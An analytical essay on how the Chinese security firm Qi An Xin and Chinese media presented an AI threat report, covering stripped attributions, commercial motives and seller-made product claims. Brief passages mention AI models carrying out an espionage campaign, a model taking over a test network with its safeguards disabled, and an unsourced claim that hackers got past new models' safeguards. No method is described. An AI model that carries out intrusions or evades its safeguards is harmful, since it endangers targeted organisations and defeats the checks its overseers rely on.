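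The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public couldn't simply ask the released version to do the same. A setup error also gave the models a head start. No security team was watching the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder during those five hours and shut it out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

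Qi An Xin's forecast was therefore right about the direction and only slightly too early. By March 2026 attackers had used a system that carried out most of a real espionage campaign, and within another month a model had taken over a simple test network on its own. No model succeeded against a well-secured network until December 2026, about nine months later than forecast, and the institute has yet to show that a model can do so while defenders are fighting back.

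## How Qi Xiangdong and Chinese media presented the findings

Chinese coverage of the report drew mainly on its opening summary, and so left out Onfido's name and most of the doubts raised in the body. Qi Xiangdong argued separately for using AI in cybersecurity, and his argument hardly depended on the report's percentages.

### How Onfido's name disappeared

On 18 March 2024, the news site Huanqiu carried an article from the telecoms newspaper *Renmin Youdian Bao* under a headline about deepfake fraud growing by 30 times. The arithmetic is right, but the article cites only Qi An Xin's report as the source of the number. It follows the summary closely and quotes no outside critic. Its only expert is an unnamed AI specialist at Qi An Xin, who repeats the report's remark that people overestimate important technologies in the short run.

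The text reads like a press release. Its byline is "Qi Xin", which shares a first character with the company's Chinese name and sounds like a short form of it. This could be a pen name for the company's press office or a coincidence.

The article also changed what was attributed to Qi An Xin's threat-intelligence centre. In the summary, Qi An Xin says the centre found the ten or more state-backed attacks, then adds, without a source, that new AI-based methods have caused serious harm around the world. The article leaves out who found the attacks and cites the centre as the source for the claim of worldwide harm. Readers would think this claim came from the company's monitoring, although the body of the report partly contradicts the claim.

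Towards the end, the article repeats the report's advice that companies and public bodies promptly deploy AI security frameworks, assessment services and detection tools. It doesn't mention that Qi An Xin offers all of these.

The company had already used the 3,000% figure to support a product. Gelonghui reported that, in answering investors on 1 March, Qi An Xin called deepfakes a common threat, cited the rise and then described its "Rocky" platform as having mature capabilities for AI images and video. The English version calls these "counterfeiting" capabilities, presumably a mistranslation of a term for detecting fakes. An investor could easily take the figure as a sign of growing demand for the product, but Onfido's number was weak evidence about China, Qi An Xin's home market.

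The figures later appeared in a more authoritative publication, the *人工智能风险治理报告（2024年）* ("AI risk governance report 2024") from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The report repeats both percentages at the start, beside a count of AI incidents from Stanford University and an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect 40% of jobs. This placement makes one British firm's customer data look like a global statistic.

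CAICT does cite a source, but its footnote leads to Qi An Xin's report, which doesn't mention Onfido until the tenth threat. CAICT was also well placed to ask where the numbers came from. According to Qi An Xin's July 2024 magazine, CAICT had recently certified one of the company's products for protection against ransomware.

By contrast, the OECD entry from November 2023 names Onfido in its first sentence, so readers can look up whose customers Onfido checked and what it counted. Without the name, readers have no obvious way to learn that the 3,000% figure describes attempts to pass one company's identity checks.

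### The forecast that changed owners

The report also attributes its main forecast inconsistently. In the summary, Qi An Xin itself expects the malicious use of AI to grow rapidly over the next ten years and seriously threaten political, cyber, physical and military security, but in the body, this is what "the industry generally" predicts.

Global Times' *China to accelerate integration of cybersecurity and AI to deal with risks* (2024) reports on a group interview with Qi on 1 March. It attributes the forecast to "some experts", leaves out physical security, and then gives Qi's views on "this hotly debated topic". Readers would naturally assume that independent experts had made the forecast and that Qi was responding to them, but his own company had just published it.

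The change may be innocent, since many people in the industry did expect malicious use to grow, and the phrase "some experts" is the newspaper's, not a quotation from Qi. Still, it makes one company's opinion look like a consensus. The forecast is also too vague to test, because nobody says how much growth would count as rapid or how to measure it.

### Qi's case for "AI + security"

In the interview, Qi described three kinds of risk. He said AI worsens existing threats such as data leaks and fraud. It also gives attackers an advantage over defenders, because people who can't code can now become hackers and professional groups can use AI to improve their methods. The third risk he described is military, from autonomous weapons.

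Qi said that tools such as ChatGPT were causing "an explosive growth in the number of attacks", but he gave no percentage. This claim is stronger than those in the report, which describes the effect of AI on real phishing as unclear. Some of his other remarks match the report almost word for word, including the warning that seeing may no longer mean believing and the description of AI linking networks, decision-makers and operators in war, so the interview is not independent support for the report.

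Qi argued that to address these risks, China must solve data security first, because AI depends on large amounts of data. He also wanted defenders to use AI against AI, with people directing the machines, and wanted security companies to work with leading firms in other industries.

Qi made the fullest argument for AI in defence at the Beijing Network Security Conference in June 2024. Qi An Xin's magazine printed the full text in that month's issue. He starts with a shortage of people. Security equipment produces huge numbers of alerts, and people have to examine most of them because wrongly blocking harmless activity can interrupt a customer's business. Companies used to accept that they would miss some attacks, but Qi argued that they can no longer do so now that professional and state-backed groups are the main attackers.

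He supported this with a survey of organisations with more than 10,000 employees. In 86% of them, fewer than ten people worked in security operations, and they examined under 5% of the alerts. Only 1% had more than 30 such staff, who examined just 10%. Qi added that his company had handled 2,959 emergencies and that, at every breached organisation, the equipment had raised an alert that nobody dealt with.

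The shortage is a good reason to automate the sorting of alerts, and it would exist even if attackers never used AI. The evidence from the emergencies is weaker. When equipment raises thousands of alerts a day, investigators can nearly always find one afterwards that pointed to the attack, but that doesn't prove staff or an AI system would have recognised it in time.

Neither the 3,000% nor the 1,000% figure appears in the speech or in the July magazine's short accounts of Qi's talks in Fuzhou, in Yangzhou and at Beijing Jiaotong University in May and June. His company used the percentages in its publicity, but he doesn't seem to have relied on them himself.

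Qi's proposal to the Two Sessions asked for subsidies and a dedicated fund for "AI + security". According to the March magazine, it covered supply, demand and the training of specialists. The name was timely, as the government's annual work report introduced an "AI+" initiative that month.

Qi also told Global Times that cybersecurity should make up more than 10% of IT budgets in China. He put the share at around 3%, compared with about 16.4% at American civilian federal agencies. The comparison is loose because he didn't say which Chinese organisations the 3% covered.

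Qi was asking for public money and higher spending at a difficult time for his industry, and few companies stood to gain more from higher spending than Qi An Xin. The consultancy CCID, whose findings appear in the July magazine, ranked the company first in the Chinese market in 2023, with revenue of 6.44 billion yuan and a 6.5% share. CCID also reported that customers had generally cut or postponed their security budgets that year.

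### The product launches

Qi An Xin publicized the report at about the same time as it released new AI security products. On 1 March the company answered investors' questions and Qi gave his interview. A package of AI security products followed soon after the report, and on 20 March the company put a new version of QAX-GPT on general sale. QAX-GPT, a "security robot", is alert-sorting software built on a language model.

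In his letter in the March magazine, the editor, Li Jianping, openly connects these events. He moves from Qi's proposal to the report, then to the product package and the robot, and ends by telling readers that it is time to plan their "AI + security" investment. He writes that organisations have to take part and can choose only whether to act early or late.

The June conference linked the threat to a remedy even more directly. Visitors could scan their faces and watch the exhibition's software produce a fake video of a film star in real time. Staff then said that Qi An Xin's AI institute could recognise such fakes at a glance.

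All this is consistent with a company using fear to enlarge its market, but also with one that believes its own warnings. A security company that considered a threat serious would build defences and recommend them, and would be failing its customers if it didn't. The body of the report supports the second explanation, since a pure sales document would be unlikely to call AI password guessing nearly useless or suggest that criminal language models might be scams.

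Global Times' *AI significantly empowers cyberattack chain* (2024) quotes similar concerns from Xiao Xinguang, another member of the political advisory body, but he also works for a security company, Antiy. Li Dongsheng, who heads the electronics maker TCL, is a more useful comparison because he has different business interests. In March 2025, Global Times reported that he planned to propose stronger controls on deepfake fraud, including a duty for users to label deepfakes when they publish them, which wouldn't require anyone to buy a security product.

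The specialist reading is more convincing for the general warning than for the way the company used its figures. A robot that sorts alerts from a company's network does not stop a fraudster from fooling an identity check or posing as a finance director on a video call. At most, the 3,000% figure could support the case for a deepfake detector. The case for the robot rests on the staff shortage, for which Qi had more relevant evidence.

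The company's claims about the robot also varied. By November, Qi was comparing it with "top-tier" human analysts, according to *Qi Xiangdong* (2024), China Daily's report on his remarks at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.

| Date in 2024 | Who made the claim | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Qi | 70 times as efficient at handling alerts |
| March | Qi An Xin's magazine | More than 60 times as efficient |
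| June | Wu Yunkun, the company's president | Equal to 50–60 security engineers |
| November | Qi | Equal to 60 top-tier analysts |

These figures are similar enough that they may come from the same tests, but all of them come from the seller. In his June speech, Qi cited a customer that received more than 100,000 alerts a day, of which its 12 operations staff could examine 6,000. He said that with the robot, the customer examined them all, missed 0.05% and found more than 700 real threats that people had overlooked. Calculating a miss rate requires knowing which alerts were real, and Qi didn't explain who had established that. China Daily printed the comparison with 60 analysts without an outside assessment.

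Qi also broadened his subject at Wuzhen, where he warned about the risks of connecting vehicles, roads and cloud systems, according to the Shanghai government's *Cybersecurity center stage at World Internet Conference* (2024). The contents page of Qi An Xin's March 2025 magazine lists an interview with him on security innovation in the AI era for *Focus Interview*, a state television current-affairs programme.

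### The claim about Anthropic's models

On 22 June 2026, Qi An Xin opened a five-day series of product launches. According to Wang Jia and Xiao Feng's (2026) *Yangtse Evening Post* article *告别“哪里漏补哪”* ("No more patching wherever it leaks"), Qi said at the opening that hackers had "broken through" two new Anthropic models 72 hours after their release. He said this confirmed that even the best models have security flaws and that cyberattacks have moved from the workshop to the industrial age.

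Qi presumably meant Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced on 9 June. The article doesn't identify the hackers, describe what they did or give a source, so the claim remains unconfirmed. "Broken through" could mean that someone persuaded the models to ignore their safeguards, or that someone broke into the systems that run them.

Even if the claim is true, it supports only the first of Qi's conclusions. A way around a model's safeguards would show that the model has a flaw, but not that attackers work on an industrial scale. The espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 would have been much better evidence of attacks on that scale.

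Other outlets left the claim out. The Paper's *奇安信AI安全系列新品发布周启幕* (2026) ("Qi An Xin's AI security launch week opens") briefly reports the launches and Qi's advice to build defences that work even when systems contain flaws. On 3 July the state news agency Xinhua published an interview by Zhan Peng and Hu Aoshuang (2026), *专访齐向东* ("Interview with Qi Xiangdong"). Qi called security the "bottom line" for digital technology. Asked what makes a city's technology "friendly", he listed all five new products, including a platform for securing AI agents and an AI security gateway. The interviewers didn't challenge him on any of them.

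Besides reporting the launch, Wang and Xiao wrote that "the industry" believed Qi An Xin was seizing the commanding heights of AI security, but they did not name anyone who held that view.
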